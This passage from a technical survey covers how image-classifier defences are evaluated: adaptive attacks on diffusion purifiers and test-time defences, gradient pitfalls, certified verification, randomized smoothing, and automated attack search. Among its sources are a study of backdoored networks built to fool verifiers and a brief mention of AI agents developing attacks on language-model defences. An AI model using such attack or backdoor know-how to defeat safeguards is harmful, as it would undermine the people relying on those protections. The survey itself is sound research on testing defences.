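Step 2 would have exposed the bug at once. Step 3 matters just as much here because the attack works on an altered copy of the model. If the evaluator forgets to put CrossMax back, the attack breaks a different defence from the one proposed. Fresh random draws also reveal perturbations that worked only with one particular noise pattern. If the attack script saves ordinary 8-bit image files, rounding cannot push a pixel's change past the limit of 8/255, which is a whole number of 8-bit steps, but it can undo a perturbation that only just worked.

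Keeping the checking script separate from the attack helps because the two share little code. A check inside the attack loop would probably have used the same wrong "original" and found every image within bounds. The defence's designers can also use the saved images to verify a break without running the attack, which would have shortened this dispute considerably.

### The reply and an independent test

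In his note of January 2025, Fort accepted that the defence is somewhat vulnerable to adaptive attacks but called its remaining robustness "non-trivial". He objected that the evaluators had attacked a demonstration model from a public notebook. His own preliminary figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100 came from a version that used votes from all 54 layers. That figure is compatible with the later 14%, given the different models and the small sample. Both are less than half of the 48% in the original paper, though the 48% was for three self-ensembles combined.

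Fort's other argument is that some successful attacks also change what people see. This could defend the original claim only if such cases were very common. Bartoldson and colleagues, who studied a different model on CIFAR-10, counted only about 7% of images as invalid.

For his master's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) rebuilt the self-ensemble independently, then switched to the designers' code once it became public. He attacked it with FGSM, PGD and geometric patterns laid over the image. The voting layers outperformed the final layer alone in all the difficult tests. But the best training recipe combined the random noise and a shuffling of the resolutions with light adversarial training, and Jabary concluded that "zero-cost robustness" was unattainable without adversarial training. The model needed graphics processors with at least 80 GB of memory, which limited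 his full evaluation to CIFAR-10, a dataset he warned was too easy to be representative.

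## Testing defences that use randomness or clean the input

Defences that randomise or clean an image at prediction time are the hardest to evaluate. The same image can get different answers in different runs, the gradients are noisy, and backpropagation through the whole computation may need more memory than a graphics processor has.

One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked was a generative classifier, which models what images of each class look like and picks the class whose model best fits the input. If such a classifier estimates its scores from random samples, and therefore mislabels an unmodified image in 5% to 10% of runs, an attacker can get a wrong label by submitting the same image repeatedly, without perturbing it.

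### How errors add up over repeated tries

If the model errs on an image with probability p in each run, and draws fresh random numbers every time, it answers correctly in all of n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A majority vote has the opposite effect. The last column below shows the chance that a vote over 11 runs is wrong, assuming every wrong run outputs the same class.

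| Error rate per run | At least one error in 10 tries | At least one error in 50 tries | Majority of 11 runs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | under 0.001% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 99.99% | nearly 100% | 75% |

Here p is the error rate for a single image. The average error rate over a test set doesn't show how much an attacker can gain by resubmitting images. If a model with 5% average error always misclassifies the same 5% of images, resubmitting gains the attacker nothing. But if it misclassifies each image in a random 5% of runs, trying each image ten times will produce at least one error on about 40% of images.

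Under a fair success rule, the attacker gets as many tries as the real system would allow. The unmodified images get the same number of tries, because otherwise the evaluator would blame the perturbation for errors the model would have made anyway.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that testing a single run underestimates the risk when an attacker can resubmit the same input. They counted an attack as successful if the defence failed in any of ten runs, which matches a login system that blocks the user after ten attempts. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, object that a spam filter often sets no such limit, and they recommend that defenders take a majority vote across runs. They also call testing a single run statistically invalid. However, averaging single-run results over a large test set gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy against an attacker who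 gets one try, though one run reveals little about any one image.

### Diffusion purification

Most recent work on purification uses diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. The best-known defence of this kind is DiffPure, from 2022. It processes an image in three stages:

1. Mix the image with random noise: √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps. Each step runs the diffusion model once and usually adds a little fresh noise.
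3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure takes about 100 denoising steps. With a standard noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, and the standard deviation of the added noise is roughly five times the attacker's limit of 8/255. The noise has to be strong enough to mask the perturbation without destroying the object in the picture. The diffusion model, trained only on clean images, is then meant to restore a clean one. The classifier needs no adversarial training.

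Researchers disagree about how much of the protection from diffusion-based purification comes from restoring a clean image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the protection to randomness in the added noise and the denoising steps. If that is right, the measured robustness depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets.

### Getting a gradient through the purifier

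Each denoising step runs a network with tens of layers, so the full computation has thousands of layers. Backpropagation normally stores every layer's intermediate values, which takes too much memory at this depth. Attackers have avoided this problem in four ways.

BPDA with the identity function leaves the purifier out of the gradient calculation. This takes little compute but makes the gradient inaccurate, because the purified image depends on the input in a complicated way.

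The adjoint method, used in DiffPure, treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation to recover the gradient without storing the intermediate steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice the numerical solver limits its accuracy.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) introduced a surrogate purification process that removes the same amount of noise in far fewer steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate and tests it on the full process.

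Checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the full process:

1. Run the purifier once and save the image after every step, but not the network's internal values.
2. Take the last step, recompute it from the saved image, and backpropagate through that step alone.
3. Discard its internal values and do the same for the step before it.
4. Continue until the gradient reaches the input.

This technique requires one additional run of the purifier. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) used it against diffusion purification and reported that it cut memory use by more than a factor of ten.

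Checkpointing is exact only if the second run repeats the first, and Kassis and colleagues found several implementations where the two runs might not match. In one case, rounding made the time value given to the diffusion model differ slightly between the runs. Over 100 steps on a CIFAR-10 image, the resulting error was as large as the gradient. The DiffHammer code combined images from a fine sequence of steps with gradients for a coarser one, and its error was about as large. Kassis and colleagues measured each effect on a single image, so the sizes may differ for other images.

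Another mistake affects attacks on guided purifiers, which compare the image with the original input at every step to preserve the input's content. The input also influences the result through these comparisons, but earlier attacks left that influence out of the gradient. MimicDiffusion is an extreme case because it starts from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.7%, but with the missing gradients restored, accuracy fell to 25.8% under a majority vote over 128 runs and to 2.7% when a single failed run counted as a failure.

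Using too few random draws also weakens an attack. Earlier attacks used 10 to 20 draws per step for EOT, but Kassis and colleagues found that the gradient's variation kept falling up to about 64 draws.

### DiffPure's accuracy under successive attacks

The table gives results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. The results in rows 1, 2 and 4 are as cited by Kassis and colleagues or by Lee and Kim.

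| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | Success rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | adjoint | AutoAttack | one run | 70.6% |
| Original method, PGD | adjoint | PGD with EOT | one run | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | one run | 46.8% |
| Kang and colleagues | adjoint | AutoAttack with an extra loss | one run | 46.9% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | AutoAttack, 10 steps, 128 draws | one run | 48.1% |
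| Kassis and colleagues | exact | AutoAttack, 20 steps, 10 draws | any of 20 runs on the final image | 30.9% |
| Kassis and colleagues, larger classifier | exact | AutoAttack, 100 steps, 10 draws | any of 10 runs at each step | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues, larger classifier | exact | AutoAttack, 100 steps, 10 draws | majority of 10 runs | 39.5% |

Lee and Kim used 512 test images and Kassis and colleagues 256, which gives margins of about four and six points either way.

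When the attacker has one try, three different attacks each reduce accuracy to about 47% or 48%, so the original claim was more than 20 points too high. The main cause was probably the weak gradient, since Lee and Kim's PGD attack reduced accuracy by 27.5 points more with the surrogate than with the adjoint method. BPDA was weaker still and left accuracy at 81.5%.

Measured robustness also depended on the attack. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack but 46.8% under PGD with EOT. They recommend testing diffusion purifiers using PGD with EOT, and computing the full gradient wherever memory allows.

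The fall from 48% to 17% has more to do with the success rule. In the 17.2% row, Kassis and colleagues checked ten purified copies after each of up to 100 attack steps, so the attacker could get up to 1,000 runs per image. They compared the result with a clean accuracy of 89.1%, measured with one run per image. Some of the drop must come from the extra runs, but measuring how much would require a clean baseline under the same rule. Gradients still mattered under this rule, because the standard attack in the DiffHammer code had left accuracy at 36.9%.

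A majority vote over several runs gives a more stable accuracy figure. Increasing the number of runs from 10 to 128 raised DiffPure's accuracy from 39.5% to 47.7%, even though the attack also averaged its gradients over 128 draws. Each 128-run prediction took about 27 seconds. On ImageNet at 4/255, with a majority vote over eight runs, accuracy under attack was 29.7% for a convolutional classifier and 32.8% for a vision transformer.

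DiffPure therefore provides some robustness to norm-bounded attacks, since its classifier has none on its own. But these figures are below the 53.4% average of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench.

Correct gradients mattered more than attacks designed specially for diffusion models. Kang and colleagues added a loss that pushes the denoised images away from their noisy counterparts at intermediate steps, so that the attack wouldn't depend on a gradient passed through the entire chain. When Kassis and colleagues reran this attack with exact gradients, it left DiffPure with 39.5% accuracy under a majority vote, the same as the ordinary attack. On the ImageNet transformer it was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving 42.2% accuracy instead of 32.8%. They argue that an accurate gradient is enough to steer the purifier, which is itself a neural network with exploitable errors.

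### Low-frequency perturbations

*DiffBreak* also reports accuracies near zero, but under a different threat model. Its attack must keep the LPIPS distance between the original and altered images below 0.05, rather than meet a norm bound. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. The attack passes the image through a chain of adjustable smoothing filters, which spread each change over neighbouring pixels. Random noise is less effective at hiding these broad, smooth changes than at hiding patterns that vary from pixel to pixel.

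Under a majority vote over 128 runs, DiffPure kept 2.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one classifier and 3.1% with another. On ImageNet, with eight runs, it kept 0% with all three classifiers tested.

These figures can't refute a claim about 8/255, since the attack may change pixels by more than that. They do count against a common argument for preferring purification to adversarial training, which is that purification will stop perturbations of every kind. The threshold of 0.05 comes from earlier work, and Kassis and colleagues support it with sample images rather than a new study of human observers. The weakness also appeared when DiffPure was put in front of an adversarially trained network, which left only 0.8%.

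### Nine defences that adapt at test time

Purification belongs to a group of defences that run an optimisation for every input, changing either the image or the network before predicting. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-evaluated nine of them on CIFAR-10 and compared each with its static model, the same classifier without the optimisation. They limited perturbations to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where the limit was 2/255.

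| Defence | Prediction time | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (adds a differential-equation layer) | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| HD (perturbs the input again) | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| AID-Purifier | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| ATLD with input repair | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
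| Closed-loop control | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| ADP (denoising purification) | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |

Four defences were more robust than their static models, one was equally robust and four were less robust. All four that improved started from a model with little or no robustness. None of the five defences built on an already robust classifier made it more robust. Only ADP produced a large gain, and Lee and Kim later measured almost the same accuracy for it, 33.5%. Adversarial training achieves much higher accuracy and doesn't make predictions 176 times slower, as ADP does.

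Several original evaluations attacked the static model and transferred the results to the full defence. This is a reasonable test, but AutoAttack's code returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the model it is attacking, so if the static model is already robust, most of the "attacked" images are clean. SODEF kept 60.9% accuracy against images transferred this way. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred the perturbations with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the static model, accuracy fell to 52.2%. Lee and Kim later reduced it to 49.3% by backpropagating through the whole defence.

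The anti-adversary defence moves each image in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence in its current prediction. This should hardly ever change the predicted class, so it can't correct a mistake. Instead, it flattens the loss, which hinders any attack that relies on gradients or class scores. Croce and colleagues used an attack called RayS, which needs only the predicted label. After 10,000 queries per image, the model had the same accuracy with and without the defence.

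Breaking self-supervised purification required a better version of BPDA. The attack averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images, instead of taking the gradient at the final purified image, to push the whole sequence towards an error. Accuracy fell from the claimed 51.0% to 3.7%.

For random defences, Croce and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed to separate the effect of randomness from that of the optimisation. "Reversal with natural supervision" kept 58.4% accuracy with random draws and 56.4% without, so randomness explained little of it. They ran this defence on batches of 50 images instead of 512 to save memory, which may have weakened it slightly.

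### TARO

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, May 2026) reported 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 without adversarial training, far above all of these results. The most robust adversarially trained model in Bunzel's collection has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack.

TARO starts from the input image and adjusts it over about 20 iterations. In each, a diffusion model denoises two copies, one with a lot of added noise and one with little. The heavily noised copy loses more of the perturbation but also more detail, and the other preserves both. TARO moves the image towards

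target = coarse + γ · (fine − coarse)

where "coarse" and "fine" are the two denoised copies. With γ = 1.4, the target goes beyond the fine copy and exaggerates its detail. A second version, TARO-3, uses three noise levels and produced the 88.6%. The AA variants add a model trained on examples of adversarial perturbations.

The headline figure comes from PGD with 20 steps and 20 draws, on 512 images per trial. This attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient instead of backpropagating through all the iterations. Wesego and Rooshenas also ran AutoAttack with the full gradient, on 128 images:

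| Version | PGD, approximate gradient | AutoAttack, full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| TARO-2 (two noise levels) | 88.3% | 71.1% |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.9% | 87.5% |

TARO-2 lost 17 points under the more complete attack, but TARO-2-AA showed no such drop. TARO-2's 71.1% was measured on only 128 images, which gives a margin of about eight points either way, so the true figure could be above or below that of the best adversarially trained model.

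The paper itself explains why incomplete gradients are a risk here. A purifier that optimises the image takes steps of the form

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η · ∇G(zₜ)

where G is the purifier's own loss and η its step size. To differentiate through such a step, the attacker needs the derivative of ∇G, which is a second derivative of G. The widely used software library PyTorch discards the information for this by default. The attack then treats the correction as a constant, which amounts to BPDA with the identity function. CLIPure, an earlier purifier of this type, had a reported accuracy of 91.1% under AutoAttack. When Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing derivatives, it fell to 0%.

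TARO-2-AA was the only version of TARO tested against the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*, using 64 images in each of three trials. It kept 90.1% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of about 92%, while the same attack reduced a version of DiffPure to 0%. TARO-2-AA may be robust to such changes, or the attack may not have worked properly against it. Under an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, plain TARO-2 kept 69.2% accuracy, less than the 82.1% listed for DiffPure. Adding a term that makes the denoised copies agree raised TARO-2's accuracy to 89.0%.

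The most important missing test is PGD with EOT and the full gradient, which Lee and Kim recommend and which could be much stronger than AutoAttack here. The paper also doesn't report accuracy against an attacker who can resubmit an image until the defence fails once. Its largest images come from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where TARO-2 kept 72.3% accuracy under the approximate attack.

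## Proving robustness instead of attacking

Each accuracy in the previous section is an upper bound on robust accuracy that a better attack could lower, as happened to DiffPure's 70.6%. Certified accuracy is a lower bound that holds against every attack, including those not yet invented, but only for the norm, perturbation size, model and arithmetic that the proof assumes.

To certify an image, a verifier must show that the true class keeps its lead over every wrong class i:

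min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [z_y(x + δ) − zᵢ(x + δ)] > 0

where z are the logits. PGD looks for a perturbation that makes this lead negative, whereas a verifier computes a number that the lead can't fall below. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every network. Most verifiers therefore start with a cheap, cautious estimate.

### Bound propagation on two neurons

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, a and b. Both are 0.5 in the original image and ε is 0.1, so each can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The network has two hidden neurons:

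h₁ = ReLU(a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

The true class leads by 0.3 − h₁ − h₂. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

1. Both a − b and b − a lie between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2.
3. The lead is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

A negative result does not show whether the image is robust. Step 3 assumes that a exceeds b by 0.2 while b exceeds a by 0.2, which is impossible. The true minimum is 0.1, so the image is robust even though IBP failed to show it.

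Linear bound propagation avoids this mistake by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. For u between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(u) never rises above the straight line (u + 0.2)/2. Therefore

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (a − b + 0.2)/2 + (b − a + 0.2)/2 = 0.2

The inputs cancel, the lead is at least 0.1, and the verifier can certify the image.

In a deep network, the straight-line bounds are loose at every neuron that may be either on or off, and these errors add up. Branch and bound splits the problem at one of these neurons and treats the two cases separately. In the example, if a is at least b, then h₁ = a − b and h₂ = 0. If b is larger, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = b − a. The lead is at least 0.1 in both cases. A verifier discards a case once its lower bound on the lead is positive, splits it further if the bound is negative, and stops if it finds a real adversarial example.

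Given enough time, this method can determine whether a ReLU network is robust on any given image. But 50 undecided neurons have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of on and off, so the verifier has to discard most of them in large groups.

### The 2026 verification competition

The largest regular test of these tools is an annual competition, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools ran on rented machines of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. These are its results on some of the image classifiers:

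| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 and 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 68,000 and 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The first row looks more impressive than it is, because some of the VGG-16 tasks allowed changes to only a single pixel. The transformers are about a thousand times smaller than those in practical use, and the tool still failed on more than a third of their images at a very small bound. The results don't give a success rate for ordinary test images, because the organisers of the ResNet and transformer tasks had removed the images that a simple method could certify.

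Verification is easier when training has prepared the network for it. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, usually computed with IBP. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe a leading method, MTL-IBP, which mixes this bound with the ordinary adversarial loss:

loss = α · L_verified + (1 − α) · L_adversarial

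A larger α makes the network easier to certify but usually less accurate on clean images. After tuning several methods over the whole trade-off, Kaulen and colleagues concluded that recent progress was smaller than published comparisons suggested, especially at larger bounds.

Ladner and colleagues report results for four CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. Images on which it ran out of time may or may not be robust, so adding them to the certified ones gives an upper bound on the number of robust images.

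| ℓ∞ bound | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified | Timed out | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |

At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the other network but could be more robust. At 8/255, the true robust accuracy is known almost exactly.

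### Networks that cannot change quickly

Another approach is to build a network whose output can't change quickly. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score, and the score changes by at most K for each unit of ℓ2 distance. The sign then can't change within a radius of

|score| / K

With a score of 0.3 and a Lipschitz bound K of 1, the radius is 0.3. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole network, but it is often too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can double a distance, K is 1,024 and the radius shrinks to about 0.0003.

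Designers therefore use layers that preserve distances, such as multiplication by an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) proved in *LipNeXt* that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. They replaced convolutions with shifts and trained networks with up to two billion parameters. Once such a network is trained, producing a certificate takes no more computation than making an ordinary prediction, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

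### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any network, because it never looks inside. It turns a base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which predicts the class that f would choose most often if someone added random noise to the image. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an image as follows:

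1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many f assigns to A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the probability of A that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is greater than 1/2, certify A within an ℓ2 radius of R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

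Suppose σ is 0.25 and about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get class A. The lower bound p is then about 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326,

R = 0.25 × 2.326 = 0.58

The formula comes from a worst case. Perturbing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that assign A to a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most from this move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Under that classifier, the probability of A after the move is

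Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower A's probability from 0.99 to no less than 0.63, so A still wins. A perturbation of length 0.58 could lower it to 0.5. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from these probabilities alone, because a classifier with that flat boundary would fail just beyond R.

An ℓ2 radius of 0.58 gives only a small ℓ∞ guarantee. On a CIFAR-10 image, the conversion described earlier gives

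0.58 / √3,072 = 0.0105, or about 2.7/255

To cover every perturbation of up to 8/255, the radius would have to be 1.74, three times as large.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n noisy copies get the same class, the lower bound on its probability is only α^(1/n), where α is the permitted error probability. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001,

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993

R ≤ σ · Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8σ

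For σ = 0.25, the radius can't exceed 0.95, or 3.8σ. Using more copies raises this limit very little. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 copies, which lowers the limit to 3.2σ.

More noise raises the limit but hides more of the image. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* addresses this trade-off by varying the noise level between images. It also puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise. The denoiser's estimate of the noise can be wrong, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to tolerate the resulting errors, which matter most at larger radii.

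Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images this way at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

The table compares certified CIFAR-10 models with models attacked at the same norm and ε. In the first row, the certified model is the standard 8/255 network from the competition, which its designer calls state of the art, and the attacked model is the best in Bunzel's collection. In the other two rows, the certified model is the largest CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt, and the attacked model is the network by Lai and colleagues described earlier.

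| Bound | Certified model: clean | Certified | Attacked model: clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ℓ2 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 76.1% |
| ℓ2 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 81.1% | 62.6% |

The 40-point gap in the first row is between different models, so it doesn't measure how much AutoAttack overstates robustness. The certified network is much less robust, since the verifier puts its robust accuracy at no more than 36.8%. The other network has no certificate, so in principle its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 75.3%. A figure far below 75.3% seems unlikely for an adversarially trained model, because better attacks have lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network by only about two points. Getting a proof at this bound means accepting much lower accuracy, as the certified network is less accurate on clean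 images than the other is under attack.

The second row shows that LipNeXt is more robust than the other network to perturbations of up to 36/255, which attacks alone can never establish. LipNeXt classifies at least 81.7% of the images correctly under every such perturbation, and the other network at most 76.1%. At 108/255 the ranges overlap, so either model could be more robust.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt certified 41.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 22.4% at 1.0, using a separate model for each radius. Smoothing had already reached 37% at 1.0 in 2019, though on only 500 images and with a small probability of error for each certificate. LipNeXt's advantage is therefore that its certificates take little compute and don't have that probability of error.

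### How a certificate can mislead

Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round them. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, while double precision gives 1. The order of operations can also change the result, and parallel hardware may change that order between runs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used such errors to find counterexamples to the results of two verifiers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples within certified radii for linear models and a neural network, and proposed interval arithmetic with careful rounding as a remedy.

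Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that careful rounding guarantees a bound only on the exact result. The deployed network may add its numbers in a different order and produce a result outside that bound. The researchers built networks with a hidden backdoor that detects the precision or order of the calculations and then changes the prediction. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Such an attack requires someone to plant the backdoor. In an ordinary network, rounding should matter mainly for images whose proven lead is close to zero.

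The verifier may also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer in the main track; the winner gave one. Some of these errors were invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. The second-placed tool, which its developers had written in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave no incorrect answers in that track.

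False proofs are hard to detect because the right answer is usually unknown. The organisers normally reject a proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, for example, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, against the winner's 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the designers of that task had already removed the images on which PGD succeeded. They warn that the task may not expose faulty verifiers. Another task deliberately includes counterexamples that PGD struggles to find. The winner lost points on one of its 60 problems, and another tool, NeuralSAT, lost points on eight. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

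A randomised smoothing certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not the base network f, which may be the model in use. Running f once on the original image is much faster, but the certificate does not apply to that prediction. The speed makes this shortcut tempting, as *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names slow prediction and certification as the method's main weakness.

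Predicting with g takes fewer copies than certifying its prediction, but the system often abstains if it has too few. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also force it to abstain with a perturbation inside the certified radius, by making two classes almost equally likely. An error probability of 0.001 applies to each image separately, so on average up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong.

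A valid certificate can cover too little to be useful. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 brightness steps in one value, or of one step in each of 1,296 values. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so changing each by one step would far exceed the bound.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy counts only correctly classified test images, but a deployed system has no true labels to check against. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius within which the wrong class is certified. If an attacker moves an image far enough past the decision boundary, the system can return a wrong answer with a valid certificate.

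## Automating attacks on defences

Most defences have no certificate, so a thorough evaluation requires designing an attack for each one. Researchers disagree about how much of that work a program can do. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that no tool could evaluate a defence comprehensively. They pointed to AutoAttack, which its designers had run on four of the thirteen defences they had studied. It only partly succeeded against two of the four, both of which the hand-made attacks broke completely. Automated search for attacks has since spread to defences of language models. *Claudini* (2026), which describes AI agents developing such attacks, argues that this kind of search should become "the minimum bar for defense evaluation".

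Tramèr and colleagues recommend running existing attacks as a sanity check, so they could accept a minimum bar. The dispute is over whether a program can adapt an attack to a new kind of defence. Their argument that someone can always build a non-robust defence to stop a given attack also applies to a search program, which amounts to one very large attack. But the argument shows only that such a defence can exist, and experiments are needed to measure how often real defences escape an automated search.

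### Searching over known techniques

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, used a genetic algorithm to build sequences from 32 existing attacks, with each attack starting from the previous one's output. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, reported that this method improved on AutoAttack by no more than 1%. They had noticed that most hand-made adaptive attacks recombine familiar parts, so they gave their own program far more options to choose from.

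Their program, Adaptive AutoAttack, can alter the network by deleting a layer or by using BPDA with one of three smooth stand-ins. It chooses among eight attacks and sets their steps, restarts and random draws. It also chooses the loss, including the logit-matching loss that defeated the noise-based detector. The search runs as follows:

1. Run Auto-PGD with each possible change to the network, and keep the version that is easiest to attack.
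2. Try 64 attack configurations on 100 images, using the results so far to pick promising settings.
3. Test the best 16 on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, then keep the winner.
4. Set aside the images that the winner fools, and repeat from step 2 until the sequence contains three attacks.

Steps 2 and 3 require 11,200 attacks on single images, whereas trying every configuration on 10,000 images would require 640,000. An attack uses the altered network only to compute the perturbation, and it counts as successful only if the original defence makes the error.

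Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defences. These are some of the accuracies under ℓ∞ attack:

| Defence | Bound | AutoAttack | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | 4/255 | 22.3% | 12.1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 4/255 | 19.8% | 11.1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.9% | 63.6% |
| The same, with a longer time limit | 4/255 | 64.9% | 17.7% |
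| A detector-based defence from 2020 | 0.03 | 77.6% | 39.5% |
| The same, with eight attacks instead of three | 0.03 | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| Random rotation before an adversarially trained network | 8/255 | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Five adversarially trained networks | about 8/255 | 57.1–62.8% | 57.2–62.8% |

On ten of the 24 defences, the search lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. The two largest gains needed the bigger budgets shown in the table. On the five adversarially trained networks, the two methods differed by at most 0.08 points. Those networks have no unusual component for an adaptive attack to exploit, and the search found only variations of Auto-PGD for them.

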